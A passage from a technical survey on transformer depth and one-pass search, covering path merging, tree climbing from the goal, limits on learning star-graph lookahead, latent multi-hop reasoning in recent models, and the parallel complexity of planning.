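| 7 | 95% (9 blocks) | 77% |
| 9 | 96% (11 blocks) | 27% |

The match was not perfect. Ten layers should handle 12 blocks, but the model reached only 62%.

Whether each further block needs another layer again depends on what a position can compute in advance. Without position information, a position cannot locate its left neighbour. If it could, one layer could check at each position whether the letter differs from the previous one, and the next layer could count the changes, so two layers would be enough for any number of blocks. For models with common kinds of position information, Yang and colleagues prove the same hierarchy with a different family of strings, but they expect the limits to show only on extremely long inputs.

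### Layers needed for k steps

| Setting | Layers | Assumptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer chain in the text | About log₂ k + 2 | One known pointer per item, none hidden by the mask | Method proved and observed in small models; need for about log k layers rests on a conjecture |
| Rearrangements of five cups | 4⌈log₂ k⌉ + 5 | Few possible combined effects | Proved sufficient |
| Train journey, choices last, with mask | k + 1 | Narrow vectors and, for the lower limit, extremely long prompts | Proved sufficient; k layers proved too few |
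| Same journey without the mask | At most 2 log₂ k + 1 | Narrow vectors | Proved sufficient |
| Two lookups in the text (k = 2) | More than 1 | H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n | Proved |
| Facts in the weights, trained models | k + 1 | Small models, k = 2 to 4 | Observed |
| Facts in the weights, construction | k | All facts in every layer, or vectors that grow like R^k | Proved sufficient |
| Facts in the weights, lower limit | At least k/(8pdH) | Attention independent of the person; at least k + 2 people | Proved |
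| k alternating blocks | k | Fixed precision outside attention, no position information, any input length | Proved necessary and sufficient; an easier version closely matched in training |

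## How do trained transformers search a graph in one pass?

Small transformers can learn to find paths through graphs, and researchers who analyzed some of them found methods similar to those that theorists construct by hand. One model tracks which vertices are connected to each vertex, and each layer can double the distance covered. Another works backward from the goal one link per layer, then adds path segments computed at other positions. As graphs grow, however, training often fails to find such a method even when the model has enough layers for it.

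### Choosing the next vertex

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on lists of one-way links in random order. Given a start and a goal, the model had to output the next vertex on a path to the goal. The links never formed a cycle, and the goal was always reachable. This is the same task as finding the next step of a proof in which every rule has a single premise, such as "if Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Models trained on such sentences behaved much like those trained on lists of links.

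Suppose two chains leave vertex 1:

1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6

1 → 7 → 8 → 9 → 10 → 11

If the goal is 6, the model has to choose between 2 and 7, and only the far end of a chain shows which is right. If the second chain stopped at 8, looking two links ahead would be enough, because the model could rule that chain out. Saparov and colleagues therefore define lookahead as

min(|P|, max |S_i|),

where |P| is the number of links on the path to the goal and the |S_i| are the lengths of the other paths from the start that share no further vertex with it. The lookahead is 5 in the example and would be 2 with the shortened chain.

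They compared three kinds of training data:

- The naive set contains random graphs, in which each vertex receives links from one to four earlier vertices. Nearly all of these graphs have a small lookahead, usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 practically never occur.
- In the star set, several chains of equal length leave the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.
- In the balanced set, every lookahead up to a maximum is equally common. Each graph has a chain to the goal and rival chains of about the same length, plus a chain leading into the start and extra vertices with random links. Without these additions, the start would always be the only vertex with no link into it, which a model could use as a shortcut.

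The models had six layers with one attention head each, and no causal mask. Each model trained on 883 million graphs of up to 41 vertices. The table shows their accuracy on new graphs. Each of the last six columns covers balanced graphs with a particular lookahead.

| Training set | Naive | Star | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
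| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

An accuracy of 49% at lookahead 20 is no better than guessing, because the model has only two options: the start vertex, a chain of 20 links and one rival chain of the same length use up all 41 vertices.

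The model trained on naive graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it could not look five links ahead. Ye and colleagues found that training data mattered in a similar way for graph connectivity.

### Tracing which attention weights matter

To find out how a trained model chooses a vertex, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its computation separately for each input:

1. They changed each attention weight of the last position in the last layer, either to zero or to the largest value in its row. A weight counted as important if the change substantially lowered the score of the model's answer.
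2. They changed the weights in earlier layers in the same way, and marked those that affected the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
3. For each important weight, they looked for the input features it depends on. They replaced a vertex number with an unused one, or removed the information about a position, and checked whether the query and key still matched. This is a form of activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's internal values with those from an altered input.
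4. Working up from the first layer, they kept a weight only if the two vectors it connects already held the features it depends on. They then discarded every weight without an unbroken chain of such weights leading to the answer.

The result is a diagram of which position copied what from where. The procedure does not require guessing the algorithm in advance, but it takes so many forward passes that it is practical only for small models.

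### Path merging

The diagrams fit an algorithm that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. Each vertex stores a set of vertices it can reach. In each layer, it copies the set stored by a vertex at the edge of its own set and merges the two. In the example with two chains, the sets grow as follows.

| Vertex | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
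| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 7 | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |

Layer 2 copies vertex 3's set into vertex 2's, which adds vertex 4. Layer 3 copies in vertex 4's set, which by then extends to vertex 6. Vertex 2's set now contains the goal and vertex 7's does not, so the next step is vertex 2. On longer chains, further layers would extend the sets to 8 links, then 16. This is pointer doubling with sets instead of single pointers, because a vertex can link to several others.

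The same method works in reverse, with each vertex collecting the vertices that can reach it. The model trained on lookaheads up to 20 appears to work this way. In 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9, vertices on the path mostly copied from the vertex one link back in layers 1 and 2, two links back in layer 3, and four links back in layer 4. Sanford and colleagues' construction for pointer chains uses the same jumps of 1, 1, 2 and 4. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, some layers apparently worked forwards and others backwards.

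Path merging counts as explaining an input if, for every vertex on the path, an unbroken series of merges leads from that vertex's token to the last position. It explained 92% to 99% of inputs in the model trained on the full balanced set, depending on the lookahead, and at most 5% in an untrained model.

These percentages probably overstate the extent to which path merging explains the models' behaviour. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, the analysis also found path merging in 84% to 87% of inputs with lookaheads of 17 to 19, even though the model was only guessing on those inputs. So a model can perform merges along the right path and still give the wrong answer.

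### Why a model trained on 12 stops at about 14

A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available in that layer. In the example, if vertex 2 copied from vertex 3 instead of vertex 4 in layer 3, its set would extend only to vertex 5 and miss the goal. In the model trained on the full balanced set, 69% to 86% of merges were maximal, compared with 65% to 80% in the model trained on lookaheads up to 12.

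This probably explains why the second model could not look much further than its training required. Its accuracy was 99% at lookahead 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16. If every merge were maximal, one layer would extend the model's reach from 8 links to 16, so a model that handled a lookahead of 12 would also handle 16. But six layers are more than a lookahead of 12 requires, and training does not reward merges that extend further than the training graphs require.

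### Training fails as graphs grow

Saparov and colleagues next trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs of different maximum sizes, up to 50 vertices. For each size, they trained 14 models on 236 million examples each, varying only the random starting weights. As the graphs grew, the share of models that reached 99.5% accuracy in training fell almost to zero.

Eight layers should be enough to search a 50-vertex graph, so too few layers cannot explain the failures. If reach doubled in every layer after the first, eight layers would reach 128 links, and no path in the graph is longer than 49. Suitable weights should therefore exist, but training rarely finds them.

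Larger models did not solve the problem either. The researchers compared models of 0.9 million to 60 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 vertices. The larger models more quickly reached a plateau where the error temporarily stopped falling, but they did not consistently need less training to get past it. Models with a causal mask and rotary position embeddings, as in most current language models, had the same difficulties.

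Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not be enough to give them robust search abilities. The evidence for this is limited because their largest model is tiny compared with current language models, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. They suggest that training on easier graphs first or using looped transformers might help.

### Writing the search down

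Saparov and colleagues also tested whether writing out the search makes it easier to learn. They used depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends, then goes back to the most recent vertex with an unexplored link. The model received the graph and the vertices visited so far and had to output the next vertex, so each pass made only one move.

Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but the models still had more trouble as the graphs grew. With graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more total computation, because they used more on each example.

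At first the models also had trouble backtracking a long way, since random graphs rarely require it. This was easier to fix than the lack of long lookaheads in the original task. The researchers inserted empty tokens at random between the visited vertices in the training examples, and a seven-layer model then learned to backtrack further. The change did not help models learn on larger graphs.

In a second format, the model made each move in two steps, first selecting a visited vertex with an unvisited neighbour and then naming one of that vertex's unvisited neighbours. Four-layer models did well at the selection but poorly at naming a neighbour in large graphs, and larger models did not learn the task more easily. Finding an unvisited neighbour does not require a long chain of steps, so limited depth does not explain this failure.

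### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a model that finds paths in trees, where exactly one path leads from the root to each vertex. Each tree had 16 vertices, and each vertex had at most two children. The input listed the links, then a goal at the end of a branch, then the root. The model wrote the path from the root to the goal one vertex at a time.

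The model still has to look ahead when it writes out the path, because at each branching it must determine which side contains the goal. Its first move can therefore depend on the whole path. The model had six layers with one head each, vectors of 128 numbers and a causal mask. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The model searches mainly by working up from the goal, using the same one-hop-per-layer method that solves the nine-token puzzle. In layer 1, the position at the end of each link copies the link's start, and the last position copies the goal. In each later layer, the last position copies the node one level higher, which lets a six-layer model go up five levels.

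Climbing a tree from goal to root is easier than descending from root to goal because a vertex has only one link into it but may have two out. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same idea with written steps. It proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find the path from root to goal if it first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

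Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether their model climbs the tree from the goal. If it does, the head in layer 4, for example, should write the vertex three levels above the goal. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same vertex at the level that head should write. For paths of up to five links, the model performed almost as well as before. On longer paths, the replacement disrupted the heads in layers 5 and 6, which must therefore do something other than climb.

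### Joining prepared pieces

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other vertices in parallel. It uses positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as those of commas, as working memory, copying a vertex into each and climbing from there. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens.

If the last position holds the path from G through C to B, and a register token holds the path from B through E to A, the last position can copy the register token's path because both contain B. This extends its own path up two levels at once. The register tokens come before the goal in the input, so the mask prevents them from attending to it. The model therefore has to compute their paths without using the goal to select which ones are needed.

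A simple classifier could read the expected pieces from the register tokens after layer 4 with a score of 93 out of 100. The researchers then replaced the vectors at these positions with vectors from another tree. This didn't affect the model on paths of up to four links and barely affected it on paths of five, but it clearly impaired the model on longer paths.

When neither method finds the whole path, the model falls back on a rule of thumb that favours vertices with further links below them, because moving to the end of a branch is wrong unless that vertex is the goal. For each link, the heads in the last two layers raise the score of the vertex where it starts and lower the score of the vertex where it ends. These effects roughly cancel for most vertices inside the tree. But the heads don't do this for links that leave the current vertex, so the vertices directly below it avoid the reduction,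 and those with links of their own end up with higher scores.

This rule may account for part of the 99.7% accuracy, because long paths in these trees have fewer branchings where the model can go wrong. The analysis covers only inputs that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, although the model was trained on shuffled lists. Brinkmann and colleagues expect the model to use a similar mechanism for other orders, but with different register tokens.

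### What one move of a depth-first search requires

Ma and Sojoudi calculate how large a transformer must be to choose each move of a written depth-first search. They measure size as the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits per number. They prove that for a graph with N vertices, a one-layer model needs a size of order N², while a two-layer model needs only about N log N. The proof checker Lean has verified their proofs. For 1,000 vertices, ignoring constant factors, that is a million bits with one layer and 10,000 with two.

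One layer is not enough because the position holding the end of a link does not yet contain the link's start, which is also why the first hop of a pointer chain takes two layers. With one layer, the last position can only collect a summary of all the ends, and this summary has to preserve information about every link, of which a graph with N nodes can have about N².

In a two-layer transformer, the first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to every vertex that the current vertex links to, but cancels the score if the search has already visited that vertex. Another head gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from. The model therefore moves to an unvisited linked vertex if there is one, and otherwise goes back. The vectors need about N numbers to record which vertices the search has visited.

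More layers let the model look ahead before each move. Layer 1 again joins the two ends of each link, and layer 2 collects the direct neighbours of each vertex. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance covered, and the last layer checks which neighbours of the current vertex can reach the goal. Including the link to the neighbour, a model with k ≥ 3 layers looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) links, which is 2 for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten.

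This construction is hard to apply to real language models. It has no causal mask, and its numbers count paths, so they grow rapidly as the sets merge. For k layers and N vertices, the proof uses precision proportional to 2^(k−3) log N bits. With ten layers and 1,000 vertices, this is on the order of a thousand bits per number, while real models often use 16. Resetting every positive count to 1 after each layer would probably avoid this growth, but the construction doesn't do this.

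The lookahead test also does not guarantee a short path. It checks only whether the goal is within range of each neighbour, and if several neighbours pass, the model takes the one with the lowest number. Suppose vertex 1 links to vertices 2 and 3, vertex 2 links to vertex 3, and vertex 3 is the goal. Both of vertex 1's neighbours pass the test, so the model goes to 2 and then 3, instead of straight to 3. The test also counts paths that lead back through vertices the search has already visited.

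It also doesn't guarantee an efficient search, because the model reverts to ordinary depth-first search whenever the goal is out of range. Ma and Sojoudi calculate the worst case for a stronger rule, which always picks the neighbour with the shortest route to the goal through unvisited vertices. Under this rule, a model that looks 9 links ahead can take 188 moves to reach a goal 10 links away if 100 vertices are reachable.

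Training can find the two-layer method under favourable conditions. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer in advance and trained only the part of the second that determines where to attend, using a single 16-vertex graph with the vertex numbers shuffled. The model then chose correct moves in all 64,325 test situations, taken from 300 random graphs. Ma and Sojoudi did not train any of the deeper models that look ahead.

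### Adding links or doubling the reach

All three methods repeatedly find a piece of the graph that begins where the current piece ends, then attach it. They differ in the size of the attached piece. The tree-climbing method attaches one link per layer, while the other two attach pieces that other positions have been extending at the same time.

| Method | Growth per layer | Reach with six layers |
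|---|---|---|
| Climbing from the goal, Brinkmann and colleagues | One link | 5 links, more with prepared pieces |
| Path merging, Saparov and colleagues | Up to double | At least 20 links in tests |
| Lookahead construction, Ma and Sojoudi | Double, in all but three layers | 9 links |

With its register tokens, the tree model falls between adding one link per layer and doubling the number of links per layer. All its positions climb one link at a time, but the last position can attach several links at once at the end.

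The two trained models differ in too many ways to tell why the tree model mostly extends paths one link at a time while the path-merging model doubles their length. Only the tree model had a causal mask. The path-merging model trained on thousands of times more examples, with lookaheads of up to 20 links, too many for six layers to cover one at a time. Training on trees with only 16 vertices may have done little to favor doubling.

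## Why do trained models plan fewer steps ahead than their depth allows?

It is hard to train a model to carry out a long procedure by rewarding only the final answer, because a procedure with one faulty step does no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to look only three to five steps ahead in a graph, although they had enough layers for many more. Models that also train on shorter versions of the problem can look much further ahead.

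### A graph without local clues

In a star graph, several branches of equal length leave a central start node. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the start, and a target at the end of one branch. It has to output the first node on that branch. For example, the links might be

8–1, 5–9, 2–7, 4–8, 9–2, 5–4,

with 5 as the start and 7 as the target. The start has two neighbours, 9 and 4. Each has one further link, the node numbers are random, and both branches are three links long, so nothing near the start shows which neighbour is right. The simplest solution is to trace the branch back from the target, from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 9.

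Xu and colleagues count the links between start and target, so they call this a three-step graph, although tracing back to the answer takes only two lookups. They leave out two-step graphs, where the answer is the target's only neighbour.

Each model trains on graphs of a single depth, and the first node is the only answer it is trained to give. A model trained only on five-step graphs cannot first learn to solve three-step graphs and then extend that method.

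Guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches. To compare results, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score. For k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A model that picks a random neighbour of the start has a skill of 0, and a perfect model has a skill of 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The researchers test each depth with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model passes at a given depth if, for at least one of these branch counts, random guessing would do as well at most once in 100,000 tries.

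### Where training stops working

Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned, or further trained, five existing language models on star graphs. Four were Qwen models, whose weights are public, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Deepest graphs learned | Numbers of branches learned at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, from scratch | 100,000 | 3 steps | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
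| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps | All five |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps | All five |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The change from success to failure was abrupt. In nearly every setting, a model's skill was either above 0.95 or close to zero.

A lack of layers cannot explain why the small model got no further than three-step graphs. Versions with 16 and 32 layers also learned those graphs and failed on four-step ones. Even at one link per layer, a 32-layer model could follow about 31 links, and a model that doubled the number of links covered at each layer would need only four or five layers for an eight-step graph. More attention heads and wider vectors did not help either, and sometimes made three-step graphs harder to learn.

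Graph size does not explain the larger models' failures. GPT-4o learned 31-node graphs with ten branches of three links but failed to learn 13-node graphs with two branches of six links.

Xu and colleagues only prompted GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, because outsiders could not fine-tune it. They switched off its written reasoning. With three solved examples in each prompt, its average skill was 0.82 on five-step graphs and 0.63 on six-step graphs. It was above chance at seven steps but not at eight. Without examples, it passed only up to five steps.

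### Models can execute more steps than training can find

Some models that had learned to solve five-step graphs also solved deeper ones without further training. Xu and colleagues put the limit at eight steps, although they also report in one passage that GPT-4o performed above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine. Models they trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. A model can therefore carry out a search that models fail to learn when trained directly at that depth.

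When these models failed on deeper graphs, they often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first one. In the example above, such a model would answer 2 instead of 9. These errors made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's mistakes. They suggest that the model traces the branch back from the target and stops too early. The skill score counts these answers as failures, and can even fall below zero, although the model has found the right branch.

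Attention patterns in the small transformer also suggest that it traces back from the target. On graphs with four or five branches that it had learned to solve, early layers attended to the target and later layers to links nearer the start. This pattern did not appear on graphs with two branches. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model follows one branch there and picks the other if the first does not lead to the target. They did not test this by changing the model's internal values.

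The task became much easier when Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the path, listing the nodes from the target back to the answer. Each forward pass makes only one lookup, and the training text shows the correct result of each. The Qwen models converged within about 20 training updates and solved almost all graphs of up to twenty steps, the deepest tested. The small transformer also solved most of the twenty-step graphs, but failed on those with ten branches.

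### Why the final answer gives so little guidance

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that long chains are hard to learn from the answer alone. Suppose the model must combine l operations and can choose each from C candidates. A candidate might be "find this node in the list and output the token j places before it". In the paper's input format, j = 2 gives the previous node on the path, and any other j gives a useless token. If any operation is wrong, the trace ends at an arbitrary node and the answer is no better than a guess.

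Only one of the C^l combinations then improves the answer. With ten candidates per operation, there are 1,000 combinations of three operations and 10 million of seven. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning time grows exponentially with the number of operations, l, if nothing indicates which combinations are closer to the right one. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for chains that alternate between the prompt and stored knowledge.

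Xu and colleagues' training curves fit this account. The small model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought its accuracy to 1/k. On three-step graphs, its accuracy stayed there for a while and then suddenly became almost perfect. On four-step graphs, its accuracy stayed at 1/k and the model began to memorise the training graphs.

The argument is simplified, because training adjusts all the weights gradually rather than trying combinations one by one. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls it an open question why a single answer token is so hard to learn from.

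### The dispute over complete failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the star-graph task and trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 large and a Mamba model on 200,000 graphs each. They reported that the models, which had to write the whole path from start to target, chose the right branch no more often than they would by guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the way language models train. In training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, not from its own output. Once it has the correct first node, it can find each later node with one lookup in the list of links. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The model quickly learns these lookups, and from then on only predicting the first node requires it to trace the whole path, so it learns nothing more about how to do that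 from the later nodes.

Two changes to the training support the researchers' explanation. When they replaced the correct earlier nodes with blank tokens, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph, some models learned the easier graphs. GPT-2 large learned the nodes nearest the target first. When they reversed the path, so that the model started at the target, even models trained from scratch learned the task.

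Xu and colleagues' three-step result shows that the failure is only partial, but the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. When Bachmann and Nagarajan varied the number of branches, each branch had four nodes beyond the start, and Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed at that depth. It could not have used the cheat, because it never had a path to write. But the cheat matters because it leaves the first node as the only useful training signal, and that was the only signal Xu and colleagues' models had anyway.

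Frydenlund then showed that small transformers can learn the task with ordinary next-token training after any of several small changes. The unchanged task still defeated his eight-layer models on graphs of only nine nodes, even with 100 million freshly generated examples, so a shortage of data was not the problem. The changes that worked included

- mixing graphs of different sizes,
- placing the target at a random point on the branch instead of always at its end,
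- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes,
- training on certain trees and testing on stars.

Frydenlund argues that each change lets the model practise parts of the problem. If the target is sometimes two links from the start and sometimes four, the model can learn to trace two links first and then four. Some of the changes leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so removing it is not necessary.

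He also found evidence that choosing between branches is not the hard part. In one experiment, the models had to list the first and last node of every branch before writing the path. They learned to find and sort these nodes, but usually not to pair the two ends of a branch, which requires following links without choosing between branches. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

The causal mask adds to the difficulty. When links are in random order, a model needs different ways of passing information along, depending on which of two links comes first. Models could learn the unchanged task when Frydenlund listed each branch's links in order, even though they were still mixed with links from other branches.

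These results help explain why Saparov and colleagues' models could look 20 links ahead. The models trained on graphs with many different lookaheads and had no causal mask. Frydenlund's methods all stopped working as he made the branches longer or added more of them, much as Saparov and colleagues' training failed on larger graphs.

Models also do better when the graph is stored in their weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) confirms that models do no better than chance when every prompt contains a new star graph, but reports that they succeed when all examples come from one fixed star, whose links they memorise in training.

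### Building up from short chains

Wang and colleagues avoid the exponential growth in training requirements by training on chains of 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., k steps. A model that has learned one length only has to learn one more doubling to handle the next, so it never has to find the whole procedure at once. Their proof holds whether the model trains on the lengths in order or all together, but the order can matter in practice, as it did when Yao and colleagues trained models on chains of stored facts.

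Xu and colleagues also tried to teach the procedure by having the model write out the steps and then gradually removing them, a method that Yuntian Deng and colleagues developed. At first the model writes the full trace from the target back to the answer. In each later stage, the researchers delete one more node from the beginning of the trace, and the model has to do that step internally. By the last stage, it writes only the answer.

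This let the small transformer solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single pass, twice the depth it had reached by direct training. With three or more branches, it still solved only three steps. On seven-step graphs with two branches, it got every answer wrong, while guessing would get half right.

Xu and colleagues attribute these limits to the model's small size. But Saparov and colleagues' six-layer models also had one attention head per layer and searched much deeper, so size may not be the whole explanation. Those models' training and lack of a causal mask may have mattered more.

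### How firm are the ceilings?

The ceilings for language models are harder to interpret than the small transformer's because language models have already trained on huge amounts of text. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on only 100 star graphs per setting. Before fine-tuning, it already had an average skill of about 0.44 on four-step graphs when given examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning may mostly have brought out an existing ability, in which case the five-step ceiling is weak evidence of what a model could discover with longer training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling for closed models, but consider this unlikely because the failures are so abrupt.

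Chance probably also plays a part. GPT-4o learned five-step graphs with three or five branches but not four, and there is no obvious reason why four would be harder. Saparov and colleagues found that random starting weights alone determined whether otherwise identical models learned to search. Repeating the failed runs might therefore raise some of the limits by a step.

The pass criterion is lenient in one respect, because a model only has to beat guessing by a small margin at one number of branches. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, 26 correct answers are enough. But the criterion can also miss real ability, because it is applied to each number of branches separately. On six-step graphs without examples, GPT-5.4 counts as failing, even though it got about 207 of 500 answers right across all five numbers of branches, compared with about 138 for guessing.

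Star graphs of a single depth are also an extreme case. Xu and colleagues chose them because they offer no shortcuts, and argue that failure on such a simple task is informative. But this design removes the partial successes and easier examples that help models learn. Proofs, programs and ordinary text contain problems of many lengths, so a model trained on them could learn to search further than these experiments suggest.

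However, general training on text does not make this easy. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years that they could find only through another person. Every model answered the corresponding one-hop question almost perfectly. On the two-hop version, most were close to guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first.

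### Results from newer models

The best models of late 2026 chain more than seven or eight steps without writing anything down. But none of the tests below uses star graphs, so they don't show whether that limit still holds on star graphs.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests that use prompts and output formats to keep a model from reasoning in writing before it answers. One of them requires a chain of lookups. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-5.5 got 63% of these questions right, while GPT-6 Astra got all 1,000, with chains of up to ten lookups.

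Chaining facts from memory is even harder. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that Astra manages four or five hops and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol two or three. One question leads from Belgrade to its airport, then to the inventor it is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. Astra always answered it correctly, and Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

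These estimates come from only 24 hand-written questions, and a model may sometimes reach the answer without taking every step. Randomly generated arithmetic makes such shortcuts less likely. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* found that Astra could complete about three times as many steps of such arithmetic as any other model tested. Its author had to redesign the test after noticing that Astra could predict some results of long calculations from statistical regularities.

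OpenAI says Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, additional depth alone is unlikely to explain these gains, and earlier models were probably not using all the depth they had.

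## What kinds of search fit in one pass?

A search fits in one forward pass if the model can explore its branches in parallel and has room for all of them. Searching a graph listed in the prompt often meets both conditions. A full search in chess does not, because the number of possible positions grows too fast, but some neural networks still play chess well with one pass per position. They combine a learned evaluation of positions with looking a few moves ahead along a few lines. Researchers disagree about whether this is the kind of search that worries them, in which a model selects plans according to a goal of its own.

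### Listed graphs, generated positions and strict procedures

If the prompt lists every link of a graph, the number of routes hardly matters, because path merging and other doubling methods record only which vertices can reach which. For example, ten diamonds joined end to end, each with an upper and a lower path, have 1,024 routes from one end to the other but only 31 vertices, so these methods record at most 31 × 31 = 961 facts.

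In most games, the input gives only a starting position, and the player has to generate the others from the rules. With three options at each move, ten moves lead to 3^10 = 59,049 final positions. If a model had a token for each final position, each token could play out its own ten moves, one per round. Ten more rounds could pass the results back, keeping the best result wherever the player chooses and the worst wherever the opponent does. Looking 20 moves ahead would take only 40 rounds, but about 3.5 billion tokens. Fewer tokens are enough if different move orders keep leading to the same few positions, because a model can treat those positions as the vertices of a graph.

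Conventional chess programs avoid most of this work by using earlier results. Once a program has found that one move leads to a draw, it can drop another move as soon as it finds a reply that makes that move no better than a draw. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning, as this method is called, examines only 485 of the 59,049 final positions. But the program must finish one part of the tree before it can skip positions elsewhere, so pruning reduces the width of the computation but adds serial steps.

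Each step of best-first search depends on the results of earlier steps. The search keeps a list of unexplored positions, expands the most promising one, scores the new positions, adds them to the list and chooses again. If an older position scores better than the new ones, the search goes back to it. In the obvious implementation, a transformer needs at least one layer per expansion, so 80 layers allow at most 80 expansions. Expanding the ten best positions at once would fit more expansions into the same number of layers, but some of that work would be wasted.

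A problem can be solved in parallel even when a common procedure for solving it is serial. John Reif proved in 1985 that reproducing the order in which depth-first search visits a graph's vertices is P-complete if the search always tries neighbours in the order listed. But checking whether the goal is reachable doesn't require that order, and can be done by doubling.

| Search | Rounds with the obvious parallel method | What runs out first |
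|---|---|---|
| Path of n links in a listed graph | About log₂ n | Tokens or vector width |
| d moves ahead with b options each | About 2d | Room for b^d positions |
| Best-first search with T expansions | About T | Layers |

### Planning that probably resists parallel methods

For some planning problems, extra width probably cannot replace serial steps. The standard evidence is that these problems are P-complete, as is Horn satisfiability.

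Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved this for planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that each action leads to other states, and rewards. The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected reward. The result holds whether the process stops after a fixed number of steps or continues forever.

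Such a process can encode an arbitrary calculation. For example, a circuit of AND and OR gates can be turned into one by making each gate a state. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which of the gate's two inputs to visit next. At an AND gate, a coin toss decides. The walk starts at the circuit's output and ends at one of the circuit's inputs, where the reward is 1 if that input is true and 0 if it is false. The planner can guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the circuit's output is true, because an OR gate needs only one true input, while an AND gate needs both, since the coin may pick either. Deciding whether the planner can guarantee the reward is therefore equivalent to evaluating the circuit, which is P-complete even without NOT gates.

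Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning parallelises well when outcomes aren't random. A plan is then a single path, and a model can find the best eight-step path by joining two best four-step paths. If outcomes are random, a plan needs a response to each one, so its first half no longer ends at one known state where the second half can start.

Choosing an action can be easier than calculating its value. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that in decision processes built from circuits, a transformer with a constant number of layers can choose the best action in every state but, if TC0 ≠ P, cannot compute the value of the best plan. A policy has to supply only the next action, while a value depends on everything that follows. In processes built from the logic problem 3-SAT, such a transformer can do neither, assuming TC0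 ≠ NP. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) concludes from the results on value that judging a situation may take more serial reasoning than a one-shot predictor can do.

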